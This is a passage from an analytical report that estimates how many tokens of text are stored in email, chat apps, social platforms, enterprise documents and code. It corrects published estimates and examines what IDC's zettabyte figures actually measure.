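Doubling an input therefore doubles the result, so the most uncertain inputs matter most. Radicati's figures for 2022 to 2026 average 362 billion emails a day. If 5% of those emails are unique, each has 50 words, five years of email are kept, and a token is 0.8 words, the stock at the end of 2026 is about 2,100T tokens. The table shows the result of changing one input at a time.

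| Input | Range | Stock of original email |
|---|---|---|
| Emails a day | 300–392 billion | 1,700–2,200T |
| Words per token | 0.75–0.8 | 2,100–2,200T |
| Mean words per email | 50–153 | 2,100–6,300T |
| Unique share | 3–10% | 1,200–4,100T |
| Years kept | 2–10 | 800–4,100T |

The number of years affects the estimate most and has the least evidence behind it. Its fivefold range, from 2 to 10, is itself a guess. Message length and the share of text that is unique each change the result about threefold. By comparison, a 30% error in Radicati's daily count, the most commonly quoted statistic, would hardly make the estimate worse.

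Setting all three uncertain inputs low gives 500T, and setting them all high gives 25,000T. If the inputs are independent, they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Combining their ranges as independent errors on a logarithmic scale gives about 1,100T to 11,000T, with a midpoint near 3,500T. The blog's 1,200T is near the bottom of that range because it combines a short mean length with a very low unique share. Villalobos and colleagues' inputs give 3,100T over five years, which is close to the midpoint.

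### Instant messages

The two estimates for chat are closer than they look. Villalobos and colleagues start from the 100 billion messages a day that Meta's apps (WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram) handled in 2020. At 4.5 tokens per message, this is 165T tokens a year. They put the total stock at over 1,000T tokens and don't say how many years it covers, but at that rate it would take about six years to accumulate.

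The 4.5-token figure is too low because they mistakenly multiplied words by 0.8 instead of dividing. Dividing gives about 7 tokens, which raises the yearly flow to about 260T and the six-year total to about 1,550T. For email, they correctly divide 500 trillion words by 0.8.

The blog Educating Silicon counts more apps and reaches a total of about 200 billion messages a day: 140 billion for Meta in 2023, 45 billion for WeChat, 8 billion for Apple's iMessage and 4 to 5 billion for Snapchat. It leaves out SMS messages, perhaps another 23 billion a day, on the grounds that most are automated or marketing. It then halves the total, assuming that the companies count messages received. Otherwise, each of Meta's 3.5 billion users would send an average of 40 messages a day, which the blog treats as too many.

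| | Villalobos and colleagues | Educating Silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 100 billion | 200 billion, halved to 100 billion |
| Words per message | 5.66 | 5.85 |
| Tokens per message | 4.5 (about 7 if converted correctly) | 7.8 |
| Text per year | 165T (260T) | 285T |
| History counted | about six years | three years, with 75% stored |
| Stock | over 1,000T (1,550T) | 650T |

After the correction, the yearly flows differ by only about 10%. The close match is partly luck, since one estimate covers Meta's apps without removing repeats and the other covers most of the world's apps and removes half. The stocks differ because one covers the equivalent of 2.25 full years (three years at 75%) and the other covers six.

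The newest traffic figures don't help much because they give only a minimum for one app. WhatsApp (2025) reports "over 100 billion messages" and 2 billion calls on a regular day. Meta's total must be higher, but it is unclear by how much. WhatsApp used to give more precise figures for New Year's Eve, its busiest day. According to iPhone in Canada's *WhatsApp Rolls Out New Year Features on Its Busiest Day* (2025), users sent 63 billion messages over the holiday in 2016, 75 billion in 2017 and more than 100 billion in 2019, and the company stopped announcing specific records after 2020. WhatsApp now reports more than 100 billion messages on a regular day, as it did for the holiday in 2019.

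If WhatsApp carried 75 billion messages on its busiest day of 2017, an ordinary day that year was well below that. Assuming a constant 100 billion messages a day for the six years before 2024 therefore somewhat overstates the stock from the early years, unless Messenger and Instagram made up the difference. But a stock measured today can include several more years at the higher rate, if users kept their messages.

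Group chats are a bigger problem, because one message in a group of ten arrives on nine phones. *WhatsApp usage patterns and prediction of demographic characteristics* (Rosenfeld, Sina and colleagues, 2018), the source of the 5.66-word average, also covers groups. The researchers paid students $12 each to let software copy their WhatsApp message records, with the content scrambled so that nobody could read it. The 111 students in the final data, aged 18 to 34, had sent and received 6.4 million messages in an average of 15 months, or roughly 130 a day each. About 58% of these messages were in groups of three or more people.

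If Meta counts deliveries, the number of distinct messages could be well under half of the total. If it counts sends, the blog was wrong to halve the total, and its estimate of the stock should be 1,300T. The students are also a narrow basis for a world average. Rosenfeld and colleagues found other age groups hard to recruit, and they dropped anyone in fewer than ten WhatsApp groups, so the sample leans towards heavy users.

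Some messages contain no text. NDTV reported that about 12 billion of the 100 billion WhatsApp messages sent on New Year's Eve 2019 were images. Removing a similar share would lower the estimates by about 12%, unless the average message length already counts images as messages with zero words. Group messages and the amount of history that apps and users keep affect the estimates much more.

### Closed social platforms

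Facebook, Instagram and Twitter (now X) hold many years of posts that search engines mostly don't index. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the amount of text on each, then use web traffic to extend the estimate to platforms they didn't examine. They estimate that Facebook has about 100T tokens, and it receives 3.6% of the world's web traffic. If text were spread over the web in proportion to traffic, the whole web would hold 100T ÷ 0.036, or nearly 3,000T tokens.

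Villalobos and colleagues repeat this for Instagram, Twitter and Reddit. They include Reddit, which is open and indexed, as a check. The four estimates range from 140T to 3,000T, with a geometric mean of 760T. The researchers use this mean as the size of the deep web and describe the estimates as accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

Even that may be generous, because none of the four yearly totals matches the inputs listed for it. The largest mismatch is for Reddit, where the paper lists 60,000 posts a day at 48 tokens each and 500,000 comments a day at 21 tokens each. That comes to 13.4 million tokens a day, or about 5 billion a year, but the paper gives 75 billion, fifteen times as much. For Instagram, the paper converts 66,000 posts a minute to "about 100 million per year", which is actually the number per day. Its yearly total must use a count closer to the right one, but is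 still too high.

The table repeats the calculation from the stated inputs, using 12 tokens for an Instagram post (the paper gives 8 to 16) and the paper's traffic shares and years of history.

| Platform | Text per year, published | Text per year, from stated inputs | Traffic share | Whole web, published | Whole web, from stated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 10T | 6.8T | 3.6% | 3,000T | 1,900T |
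| Instagram | 0.8T | 0.4T | 1.5% | 580T | 280T |
| Twitter | 1.5T | 1.0T | 1.3% | 1,370T | 920T |
| Reddit | 0.075T | 0.005T | 0.44% | 140T | 8T |
| Geometric mean | | | | 760T | 250T |

Correcting the Reddit row alone would lower the mean from 760T to about 370T, and correcting all four rows would lower it to 250T. But the mistake on Reddit might be in the daily counts rather than the yearly total, in which case 140T could be about right. Leaving Reddit out, which is reasonable for an estimate of closed text, would raise the published mean to about 1,300T.

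Averaging doesn't produce a reliable number when one method's answers differ by a factor of twenty, or more than two hundred after correction. Traffic mostly reflects reading and watching, and the amount of writing per visit varies enormously between sites. A video site, for example, can have a large share of traffic and very little text. The result also covers the whole web, not just the closed part, because it is based on shares of all web traffic.

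Counting the platforms directly is safer, even though it misses the smaller ones. For Twitter, the blog Educating Silicon estimates 375 million tweets a day after removing bots, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate 390 million. The blog's total is 11T over ten years, and theirs is 12T over twelve years after correcting their arithmetic. Both totals assume an average of about six words per tweet. Tweets in a sample from the blog author's own feed averaged nearly 32 words, so the true total could be several times higher.

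The blog estimates that Facebook holds 140T, based on 6 trillion posts by 2024 at 17.5 words each. It extrapolates the number of posts from the company's 2015 statement that it had 2 trillion searchable posts. The blog says people probably post less often than they used to, and 2 trillion posts would give only 47T. The inputs that Villalobos and colleagues list give 68T, assuming 3 billion users each write one post and five comments a month for ten years. The blog also cites a report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, boasted of having more user data than Common Crawl, which holds around 130T. If he meant text, that fits the top of this range.

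The blog adds 38T for Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, where posts average the equivalent of 38 words. Including Facebook (47T to 140T), Twitter (about 11T) and Instagram (3T to 8T) brings the total to roughly 100T to 200T, well below the 760T from the traffic method and much less than either email or chat.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that public and private text total 3,000T, with about 1,000T each from closed platforms, instant messages and the indexed web, for which they use their upper estimate. They leave out email. Based on their own inputs, five years of email would double that total.

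## How much text do companies and governments keep?

No published estimate seems to count enterprise text separately. Villalobos and colleagues cover email, messaging apps and social platforms but don't separate work from personal use. Educating Silicon mentions corporate memos and other private documents, but leaves them out because they are "small compared to email" and hard to find data on. IDC gives an enterprise share, but it is a share of data in all media, not just text.

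People write emails much more often than documents, as the blog argues, but documents are longer. A ten-page report has about 4,500 words, as many as 90 emails of 50 words each. An employee who writes 15 such emails a day and one such report every six working days writes as many words in reports as in emails. Most employees probably write fewer reports than that, but documents could still be a substantial addition to work email.

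The available evidence consists of partial figures for individual systems, mostly from the companies that sell them.

### Work email and chat

The average worker using Microsoft's office software received 117 emails a day and 153 messages per weekday in Teams, its workplace chat program, according to statistics Microsoft published from its usage records. The data run up to February 2025 and exclude education customers and the European Union.

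The figures of 117 and 153 a day may describe busy users rather than average ones. They add up to 270, close to the 275 daily interruptions from emails, chats and meeting invitations that Microsoft reports in the same article. According to its notes on method, the 275 covers only the 20% of users who receive the most. The average for all users should be well below 275, so the 117 and 153 probably come from a similar group.

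Both numbers also count messages received. Estimating the amount of text requires the number written, which Microsoft doesn't give. The gap between messages received and messages written seems to be growing, since emails to more than 20 people rose 7% in a year while one-to-one threads fell 5%.

If people write half of the 117 emails, software sends the rest, and each email reaches four people, as Educating Silicon assumes for email in general, a busy user writes about 15 emails a day. If each chat message reaches five people, the same user writes about 30 chat messages a day. At 50 words per email and six words per chat message, as on WhatsApp, the user writes roughly 900 words a day in total. Using the mean of 153 words that Kooti and colleagues found for email replies raises the total to about 2,400.

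The Enron emails are an example of stored work mail. The standard public version has about half a million messages from about 150 employees, most of them senior managers. Villalobos and colleagues measured an average of 1,618 characters (470 tokens) per message, which implies that the archive contains about 0.8 gigabytes of text, or 235 million tokens. Each mailbox has an average of about 3,300 messages and 1.6 million tokens, including received mail, quoted text and duplicates.

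Mailboxes today are probably larger than Enron's, because people sent much less email when the company collapsed in 2001. *How Much Information? 2003* (2003), an inventory by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reports that 60% of workers with email received ten or fewer messages on an average day and only 6% received more than 50.

### Shared files and internal sites

Many organisations keep their documents in SharePoint, a Microsoft system for storing files and building internal websites. Microsoft's *SharePoint at 25* reports that SharePoint has more than 1 billion users a year, who upload over 2 billion files and create 2 million sites every day. Microsoft repeats both daily counts in another announcement from 2026.

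These numbers warrant caution. *Microsoft Celebrates SharePoint 25th Anniversary with Announcements*, a commentary on the anniversary, points out that Microsoft 365 has just over 450 million paid seats, so many of the billion users may be outsiders with whom subscribers share files. Its author had also heard the figure of 2 billion files, and some higher ones, for the past few years, so Microsoft may not update it regularly.

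A count of files gives almost no information about the amount of text, because photographs, slides, recordings, spreadsheets and new copies of old documents all count as files, and Microsoft doesn't give a breakdown. Two billion files a day is 730 billion a year. If each file added one page of new writing, at 2.5 kilobytes a page, the total would be about 460T tokens, nearly as much as the indexed web. If only one file in twenty did, the total would be about 23T.

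The count also covers what is added over a period rather than the total stored, and the closest available figure for the total is even vaguer. The notes to a 2026 episode of the Microsoft Teams Insider podcast with Microsoft executive Jeff Teper describe SharePoint as supporting "exabytes of data". An exabyte of plain text would be 250,000T tokens, about 500 times the indexed web. But text could make up only a thousandth of the bytes, in which case an exabyte would contain 250T tokens, or a ten-thousandth, in which case it would contain 25T.

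There is less evidence about wikis and tickets. Some of SharePoint's new sites are internal wikis, but SharePoint adds 2 million sites a day, or about 1.6 per paid seat each year. Employees don't write that many wikis, so most of the sites presumably contain little more than a folder of files.

### Office paper and the 2% archiving rule

The most detailed attempt to count office documents is more than twenty years old. The Berkeley researchers estimated that the world's offices each year printed 10.75 billion original pages worth archiving, or about 28 terabytes as plain text. That is 7T tokens, little more than 1% of today's indexed web.

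They had no count of office documents, so they scaled up from a single archive, the US National Archives:

1. The Archives keep about 2% of what the federal government produces, choosing records of permanent historical value. They add about 500,000 cubic feet of mostly paper records a year.
2. At 200 sheets per cubic foot, that is 100 million pages.
3. The federal government employs about 2.3% of American workers. If other employers produce such pages at the same rate, the whole country produces about 4.3 billion.
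4. The last step to 10.75 billion is unexplained, but it equals 4.3 billion divided by 40%, the report's figure for the American share of the world's printed material.

The 2% rule defines what offices keep very narrowly, because it excludes 98% of documents, many of which a company might store for years without considering them historic. If the Archives' 2% is typical, offices printed 50 times as much in total, or about 540 billion pages a year. The estimate also excludes documents that were never printed, which today are the majority.

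The second step's figure of 200 sheets per cubic foot looks like a mistake. A ream of 500 sheets measures about 8.5 by 11 by 2 inches, so a tightly packed cubic foot holds more than 4,000 sheets. Folders and half-empty boxes might reduce this to 2,000, but hardly to 200. Using 2,000 sheets makes the estimate ten times as large, or about 67T tokens a year.

*How Much Information? 2003* also describes a competing estimate by the French engineering school ENST, based on the production of printing and copier paper. ENST assumed that 20% of printer paper carries original information and that organisations archive half of that, or 10% of the total. Its published result is 2,238 terabytes of scanned pages, which is about 17 billion pages at Berkeley's 130 kilobytes per scan. But the Berkeley report's own figures imply far more pages. It gives world production of printing and writing paper as 94.8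 million tonnes, at 220,000 sheets a tonne, with at least half of all paper going into office printers and copiers. If half of this tonnage went to offices, they used about 10 trillion sheets, and ENST's 10% would be about 1 trillion pages.

| Estimate of office documents | Pages a year | Plain text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, as published | 10.75 billion | 28 TB | 7T |
| ENST, as published | 17 billion | 43 TB | 11T |
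| Berkeley, with 2,000 sheets per cubic foot | 108 billion | 270 TB | 67T |
| Berkeley, as published, without the 2% limit | 540 billion | 1,300 TB | 340T |
| ENST's rule applied to Berkeley's paper figures | 1,000 billion | 2,600 TB | 650T |

The results differ by a factor of nearly 100, mostly because of different assumptions about what organisations archive. The Berkeley researchers knew of no study that had measured this for governments, businesses or schools.

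A few government collections are easier to estimate. The US National Archives held 21.5 million cubic feet of text records in October 2001. That is about 43 billion pages, or 27T tokens, at 2,000 sheets per cubic foot, but 2.7T tokens at Berkeley's figure of 200 sheets.

Courts are another large source. Educating Silicon guesses that the world's legal records contain tens of trillions of tokens. It cites the German project Open Legal Data, which has 50 billion tokens and estimates that this is 1% of the country's court decisions. The total for Germany would then be 5 trillion tokens, or about 45,000 words of court decisions for every person in the country. That seems too high, so either the 50 billion or the 1% is probably wrong.

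### Private and public code

The blog Educating Silicon estimates that there are about 20T tokens of private code and 0.78T of public code, a ratio of roughly 26 to 1. The public figure is the size of a dataset, The Stack v2, while the private figure is calculated from estimates of all the code ever written, which range from 1 trillion to about 3 trillion lines. In the blog's sample of GitHub files, lines averaged 39.4 characters, or about 10 tokens at 4 characters per token. That gives a total of 10T to 30T tokens for all the code ever written.

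The 20T is therefore the middle of a range for all code, public and private, including code that no longer exists. According to the blog, the total is an upper bound, and "a substantial amount has probably been lost forever". The number of tokens per line could also be higher. Villalobos and colleagues measured 2.53 characters per token for code with an older tokenizer, which would make the range 16T to 47T.

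The public figure may be too low, because Software Heritage, the source of The Stack v2, may well lack some public code. A commenter on the blog's article suggests that the archive might store 1% or less of publicly available code. If 0.78T were only 1%, public code alone would total 78T, which is more than the blog's estimate for all code ever written. The archive can't be missing that much unless the estimates of lines written are also far too low.

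GitHub's own figures suggest a smaller ratio. According to It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*, 63% of GitHub's 630 million repositories (project folders) were public in 2025. But 81.5% of contributions in the year to August 2025 went to private repositories, or about 4.4 private contributions for every public one.

If a private contribution adds as much lasting code as a public one, and the ratio of private to public contributions was the same in earlier years, 0.78T of public code implies about 3.4T of private code on GitHub. Code that companies keep on their own servers or with other hosts would add to this. A range of 3T to 20T for stored private code seems reasonable. The top of that range is only 4% of the text on the indexed web.

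This estimate applies to code written before AI agents became common. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents drafted over 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in September 2026, up from 17% in March. In the year to September, GitHub recorded 34.3 billion commits (saved sets of changes) across public and private repositories. It also recorded 17.9 billion pushes (uploads of one or more commits). Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026) notes that this is more pushes than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

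Comparing the 34.3 billion commits with the "nearly 1 billion" in GitHub's 2025 report would greatly exaggerate the growth. GitHub's engineers counted 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times the number in September 2025. September 2025 therefore had up to 1.5 billion, probably more than the 2025 report gave for a whole year, so the two reports must count commits differently.

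If we assume that each commit added 20 lines, one year of commits would contain about 700 billion lines, or 7 trillion tokens. That is between a quarter and two-thirds of all the code that people had supposedly written by 2024. Agents would have written much of this new code, and some of it would replace or duplicate older code.

### Databases and business servers

Databases take up a great deal of storage but contain little prose. A shop's record of a sale may have a date, a product code, a price, a card number and a branch number. A retailer that stores 10 million of these records a day, at 200 bytes each, adds 730 gigabytes a year. If its 1,000 office workers each write 1,000 words a day, they produce about 1.3 gigabytes of text a year. The sales table would grow more than 500 times as fast as the office workers' writing, even without counting the indexes, logs and backups that databases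 also need.

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much free text is stored in databases. Healthcare databases could hold a significant amount, since staff write notes on every patient.

The largest number that people cite for business information measures data that servers processed, so it has even less to do with stored text. *Business information consumption* (2011) reports that the world's 27 million business servers processed 9.57 zettabytes in 2008. At 4 bytes per token, that would be nearly five million times the text on the indexed web.

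The number comes from a study by James Short, Roger Bohn and Chaitanya Baru at the University of California, San Diego. They couldn't observe the servers directly. According to Hilbert, they tracked spending on equipment and multiplied it by a measure of performance. This measure came from standard industry tests of how fast servers handle business transactions, web pages and virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine). In their slides, *User Case Study*, they call measuring data an "inexact science" in which assumptions and methods are key.

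They estimated how much data servers processed in a year. They counted both input and output, so an email that passes through several servers counts several times. Bohn described most of the information as "incredibly transient", because servers create, use and discard it within seconds and no person ever sees it. The total averages 3 terabytes per worker across a global workforce of 3.18 billion, most of whom had no office job.

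The amount of data the servers processed also can't be an amount of stored data, because it is about 32 times the world's entire storage capacity in 2007, which Hilbert and López give as 295 exabytes.

### An estimate from the number of office workers

The partial figures don't add up to a total, but they can inform a rough one. The simplest approach is to start from the people who do the writing:

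tokens = office workers × words written a day × working days a year × years kept × unique share ÷ words per token

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 450 million | 700 million | 1 billion | Low: paid Microsoft 365 seats. High: SharePoint users a year. Middle: assumption |
| Words written a day | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | Assumption, guided by Microsoft's message counts |
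| Working days a year | 200 | 230 | 250 | Assumption |
| Years kept | 2 | 5 | 10 | Assumption; the middle is the blog's guess for email |
| Unique share | 30% | 50% | 80% | Assumption |
| Words per token | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Usual rule for English |
| **Stock of original text** | **20T** | **500T** | **7,500T** | |

Neither source counts office workers directly. Some seats belong to shop or factory staff, many offices use other software, and the billion SharePoint users may include people who don't work in an office.

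The number of words written per day is the weakest input. The calculation from Microsoft's data gave 900 to 2,400 words of email and chat for a busy user. If an ordinary office worker writes half as much, they write 450 to 1,200 words, plus documents, wikis and tickets. A middle value of 1,000 words takes about 25 minutes to type at 40 words a minute, which seems plausible for an average that includes many people who write very little.

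US federal agencies keep some records indefinitely and others for no more than six months, according to the Berkeley report. Companies' retention periods presumably vary at least as much.

The unique share has a narrower meaning here than in the estimates of worldwide email. The formula counts each message once, when it is written, which already excludes copies in other people's mailboxes. The unique share therefore adjusts only for templates, standard clauses and other reused passages. No measurement of it exists for office text. The middle value of 50% is close to the 47% of tokens that remained when Reflection AI removed near-copies from its web pages, but contracts may repeat more than web pages, and chat less.

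With the middle values, the stock is about 500T tokens, which happens to match the estimate for the indexed web. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. Changing only the words per day gives a range of 150T to 1,500T, and changing only the years kept gives 200T to 1,000T. The number of working days has little effect on the result.

The total would be as low as 20T only if every input were at the low end of its range, and as high as 7,500T only if every input were at the high end. Combining the ranges as independent errors on a logarithmic scale gives about 80T to 1,800T, with a midpoint near 400T. This narrower range depends on the assumption that the errors are independent and on the input ranges, which are guesses.

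Two rough checks are possible, one using email and the other using SharePoint files. If 700 million workers each had a mailbox the size of those in the Enron archive, the mailboxes would contain about 1,100T tokens, including received mail, quotations and duplicates. The original text would be much smaller, perhaps a few hundred trillion tokens, although modern mailboxes are probably larger. SharePoint's two billion files a day amount to 4.4 per paid seat. Most of these files probably contain little new writing, but if each had a page of new text, subscribers would average 2,000 words a day in files alone, and the middle value would be too low.

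The estimate leaves out private code, which would add 3T to 20T, and prose in databases. It also leaves out software-generated text, including automatic notifications, standard reports and the growing output of AI agents. Counting stored copies would make the total several times larger.

### Overlap with worldwide email

Adding this 500T to the estimates for worldwide email would count some text twice, because Radicati's daily total already includes work email. On the assumptions above, an ordinary office worker writes about seven emails a day. That is 370 words at 50 words each or 1,100 at 153, so email could account for about a third of the 1,000 words or all of them. If it accounts for half, about 250T of the enterprise estimate is already in the worldwide total and the other 250T is new. The new text includes workplace chat in programs such as Teams, because the two published chat estimates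 cover consumer apps. Those estimates already include work conversations on WhatsApp.

The number of office workers also provides a check on the email total. Seven emails a day from 700 million people, averaged over the whole year, is about 3 billion a day. If 5% of the world's roughly 360 billion daily emails are original, people write 18 billion a day, so 15 billion would have to come from outside office work. That is more than three personal emails a day for each of Radicati's 4.5 billion users, which seems too many now that so much personal conversation happens in messaging apps. Either office workers write far more than seven emails a day, or the original share is closer to the blog's 3%, which would make the stock of original email about 1,200T rather than 2,100T.

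## What do IDC's zettabyte figures measure?

Estimates of email, chat and office writing are based on how much people write, while IDC's figures are based on devices. Each year the firm estimates how much data the world's cameras, phones, computers, televisions and sensors create and transmit, a total it calls the Global DataSphere. Its figure for 2025 works out to about 218 zettabytes. At that rate, the world generates 2 petabytes, the size of all the plain text on the indexed web, every 0.3 seconds. But very few of those bytes are text, and IDC says people keep hardly any of them.

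### Devices multiplied by data per device

Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning (2018), in *The Digitization of the World*, a white paper for IDC, explain the method in a one-page appendix. They first estimated how many devices were in use, in more than 70 categories, by region and industry. For each category they then calculated how much data the devices create, capture, copy and consume in a year, and added up the results:

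datasphere = devices in use × data per device per year, summed over all categories

The appendix sorts the devices into four classes. The first is non-entertainment imaging, such as medical scanners and surveillance cameras. The second is entertainment, such as digital television, films and video games. The third, "productivity", includes PCs, servers and the computers inside cars and petrol pumps. The fourth is voice, which includes mobile phones. People do most of their writing on PCs and phones, but these devices also handle software, photographs, calls and video, and the white paper gives no separate figure for text.

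The total depends heavily on how much data each device is assumed to create. Reinsel and colleagues estimate that a self-driving car can create over 3 terabytes an hour, largely from its cameras. A million such cars, each driving for an hour a day, would add 1.1 zettabytes a year. That is more than half a million times the size of the text on the indexed web, but none of it would be written text.

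Assumptions about hours of use matter just as much. Hilbert reports that the world's broadcast receivers could have taken in 15.9 zettabytes in 2007 if they had run day and night, but they ran for about three hours a day on average and took in only 1.9. He also says the Berkeley researchers estimated the world's telephone traffic by assuming that people everywhere used their phones as much as the French, about 9.5 minutes per line a day. Later data showed a world average of about 18 minutes. An error of that size in the assumed output of surveillance cameras would change IDC's total by many zettabytes.

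IDC also counts the same data more than once. According to Datanami's *Global DataSphere to Hit 175 Zettabytes by 2025, IDC Says*, IDC doesn't distinguish between creating, copying and viewing data, so a popular cat picture could be counted a million times. If ten million households stream a 5-gigabyte film, they presumably add 50 petabytes to the datasphere without creating anything new.

IDC expected connected devices such as sensors, cars and household gadgets to create 79.4 zettabytes of data in 2025. According to an IDC blog post, most of the data from connected devices also comes from video devices, such as surveillance cameras, although industrial, automotive and navigation devices are the largest category by number.

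Typing can account for very little of this data. In its 2022 taxonomy, which defines its categories, IDC counted more than 6.6 billion devices that create data. Dividing even the 2020 datasphere of 64.2 zettabytes among them gives an average of nearly 10 terabytes each. An office worker who writes 1,000 words a day produces about 1.3 megabytes a year, less than a seven-millionth of that average.

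### The series since 2007

IDC has published yearly totals since the 2000s, originally under the name "digital universe". The table lists some of them alongside IDC's earlier forecasts for the same years.

| Year | IDC's figure | Earlier forecasts for that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 281 exabytes (0.28 ZB) | |
| 2012 | 2.8 ZB | |
| 2016 | 16.1 ZB | |
| 2018 | 33 ZB | |
| 2020 | 64.2 ZB | 40 ZB (made in 2012), 59 ZB (2020) |
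| 2025 | 6.9 petabytes a second, about 218 ZB | 163 ZB (2017), 175 ZB (2018), about 181 ZB (2021) |
| 2029 (forecast) | 17.1 petabytes a second, about 540 ZB | |

StorageNewsletter's *Total WW Storage Data at 6.8ZB in 2020, Up 17% From 2019* (2020) reports the figures for 2012 and 2016 and the older forecasts. FutureCIO's *IDC calls for more storage to store data*, an account of IDC's 2021 edition, reports the 2020 total. In that edition, IDC forecast growth of 23% a year, which gives the 181 zettabytes for 2025.

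The two rates per second come from *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, a 2026 presentation by IDC's chief executive, Larini, who takes them from the firm's forecast for 2025 to 2029. One slide equates the data with more than 17 billion books a second, or about a megabyte per book. That is a reasonable size for the plain text of a long book, but little of the data is text.

IDC's figure of 218 zettabytes for 2025 is 24% above its 2018 forecast. The newer figure is still partly a forecast, since it comes from an edition whose forecast period begins in 2025. IDC's 2012 forecast for 2020 was further off, at 38% below the figure it later gave. Both forecasts were too low by IDC's own later counts, so it doesn't seem to have exaggerated future growth.

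Those later counts may not measure quite the same thing as the earlier ones. IDC tracked about thirty types of technology in 2008, according to Hilbert, and more than 70 categories ten years later. FutureCIO reports that the 2021 edition added new types of data and devices and refined some assumptions and calculations. The contents page of the 2022 taxonomy lists additions, reclassifications and deletions. IDC revised the taxonomy again for 2026, and that edition covers generative AI and AI agents.

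IDC has also reworded its definition. The white paper defines the datasphere as data that people and devices capture, create and replicate. IDC's description of its forecast for 2025 to 2029 adds data that they consume. This may only clarify the definition, since the 2018 method already included a calculation for consumption.

IDC's count of connected devices also depends heavily on the definition. In the white paper, IDC forecast that more than 150 billion devices would be connected by 2025. In the blog post, it forecast 55.9 billion, or more than 150 billion if radio tags, such as those on goods in a warehouse, were included. IDC's forecast of the data from these devices in 2025 fell from over 90 zettabytes in the white paper to 79.4 zettabytes in the blog post.

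The extra 43 zettabytes in the 2025 figure could come from more data, wider counting or both. IDC called 2020 unusual because so many people were working, learning and entertaining themselves at home, so video calls and streaming could explain part of the difference. IDC's paid reports contain a section on changes from the previous forecast, but the public summaries don't give its contents.

Growth in the datasphere does not measure growth in writing. IDC's total rose by about 28% a year from 2020 to 2025. Americans' media use grew much more slowly from 1980 to 2008, by 5.4% a year in bytes and 2.6% in hours, according to a study Hilbert cites.

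### How much people keep, and how much is original

IDC publishes two figures that are much smaller than its total for the datasphere, and the first counts only the data that was kept. According to FutureCIO, people and organisations kept less than 2% of the 64.2 zettabytes of new data from 2020 into 2021, or at most about 1.3 zettabytes. The rest existed only while someone or something used it, or sat in temporary storage until newer data replaced it.

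IDC's separate storage forecast supports this. It implies that stored data grew by about 0.7 zettabytes in 2020, after deletions, which is 1.1% of the data created that year. Both numbers come from IDC, so this shows only that its two models are consistent.

The second figure, from Larini's slides, is that one tenth of content is original and the rest is "mostly regurgitation". The slides don't define "original". The figure probably comes from a section of IDC's forecast that separates created and captured data from replicated and consumed data. If so, "original" means the first recording of anything, including every hour of security footage of an empty car park. The 10% should not be treated like the share of web pages or emails that survives deduplication.

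Multiplying the two figures also wouldn't reliably show how much original data people kept, because originals and copies may have very different chances of survival. Suppose a tenth of the 2020 data, or 6.4 zettabytes, was original. People kept at most 1.3 zettabytes of everything, so they kept at most a fifth of the originals, and less if any of the 1.3 zettabytes was copies. IDC's free publications don't allow a better estimate.

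Carelessly multiplying 64.2 zettabytes by 2 percent and then by a tenth still leaves 128 exabytes, which is far too much data to be text. As plain text, it would be 32 million trillion tokens from a single year, or 64,000 times the indexed web. Most of the reduction would have to come from a further factor, the share of the bytes that are text. Hilbert has estimated such shares, though for 2007 and in compressed bits.

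### The StorageSphere

IDC measures storage separately in its Global StorageSphere, the total capacity of the disks, memory chips, tapes and other storage in use at a given time. IDC adds up the capacity installed over several years and subtracts the capacity of devices that have failed or gone out of service. It also estimates how much of the remaining capacity holds data.

The StorageSphere is much smaller than the datasphere. It was 6.7 zettabytes in 2020, about a tenth of the data created that year. IDC's *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026* gives a figure of 7.9 zettabytes for 2021, which cost $370 billion to install. If capacity then grew at 19.2% a year, the rate IDC forecast in 2021, it reached about 16 zettabytes in 2025. The world generated nearly fourteen times that much data that year.

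Part of this capacity is empty. In 2020 IDC expected the share in use to rise from about 60% in 2019 to 67.5% in 2024, with 8.9 zettabytes of data stored that year. That implies a total capacity of about 13 zettabytes in 2024.

Even people in the storage business have confused these measures. StorageNewsletter compared IDC's 2012 forecast of 40 zettabytes for 2020 with the 6.8 zettabytes IDC expected in 2020, and treated the gap as a failed prediction. David Reinsel of IDC replied that the forecast was for data created and the new number was for storage. But he then described the 8.9 zettabytes for 2024 as installed capacity, although IDC's press release gave it as data stored. The release, as StorageNewsletter printed it, also defines the StorageSphere at one point as the amount of new data created or replicated each year, which is the definition of the datasphere.

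A newer edition, IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* (June 2025), covers capacity, data stored and free space, and divides storage into consumer-managed and enterprise-managed. The public summary gives no totals. In it, IDC research manager Adam Wright says that supply problems and shifting priorities in companies are slowing the expansion of capacity.

In the 2018 white paper, Reinsel and colleagues forecast that enterprises would have 13.6 zettabytes of installed storage in 2025, over 80% of the world's total. That implies a total of just under 17 zettabytes, close to the 16 calculated from the later figures.

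IDC counts cloud providers as enterprises, so the 80% of stored data it attributes to enterprises is not all business data. The white paper explains the rising share partly by consumers moving their own data to cloud services. The enterprise share therefore presumably includes a family's holiday videos in an online account and Gmail users' mailboxes, as well as streaming companies' archives.

The enterprise share of the datasphere has a similar problem. The white paper's figures for individual industries in 2018 add up to about 17 zettabytes, or 52% of that year's total. Manufacturing was the largest of the four industries the paper examined closely, ahead of finance, media and healthcare. The paper cites manufacturers' investment in connected devices and round-the-clock operations as reasons, rather than the amount of text they produce. In healthcare, a senior IT director told IDC that a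 scan of a human head had grown from 2,000 images to over 20,000.

Under mid-range assumptions, email, chat, office writing and the indexed web together total roughly 6,000T tokens, or 24 petabytes of plain text. That is about three millionths of the 8.9 zettabytes of stored data that IDC expected for 2024. Even if formatting and extra copies made the text a thousand times larger, it would take up only 0.3% of the data. Halving or doubling IDC's storage figure would therefore not change the estimate of how much text exists.

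### Where "80% unstructured" comes from

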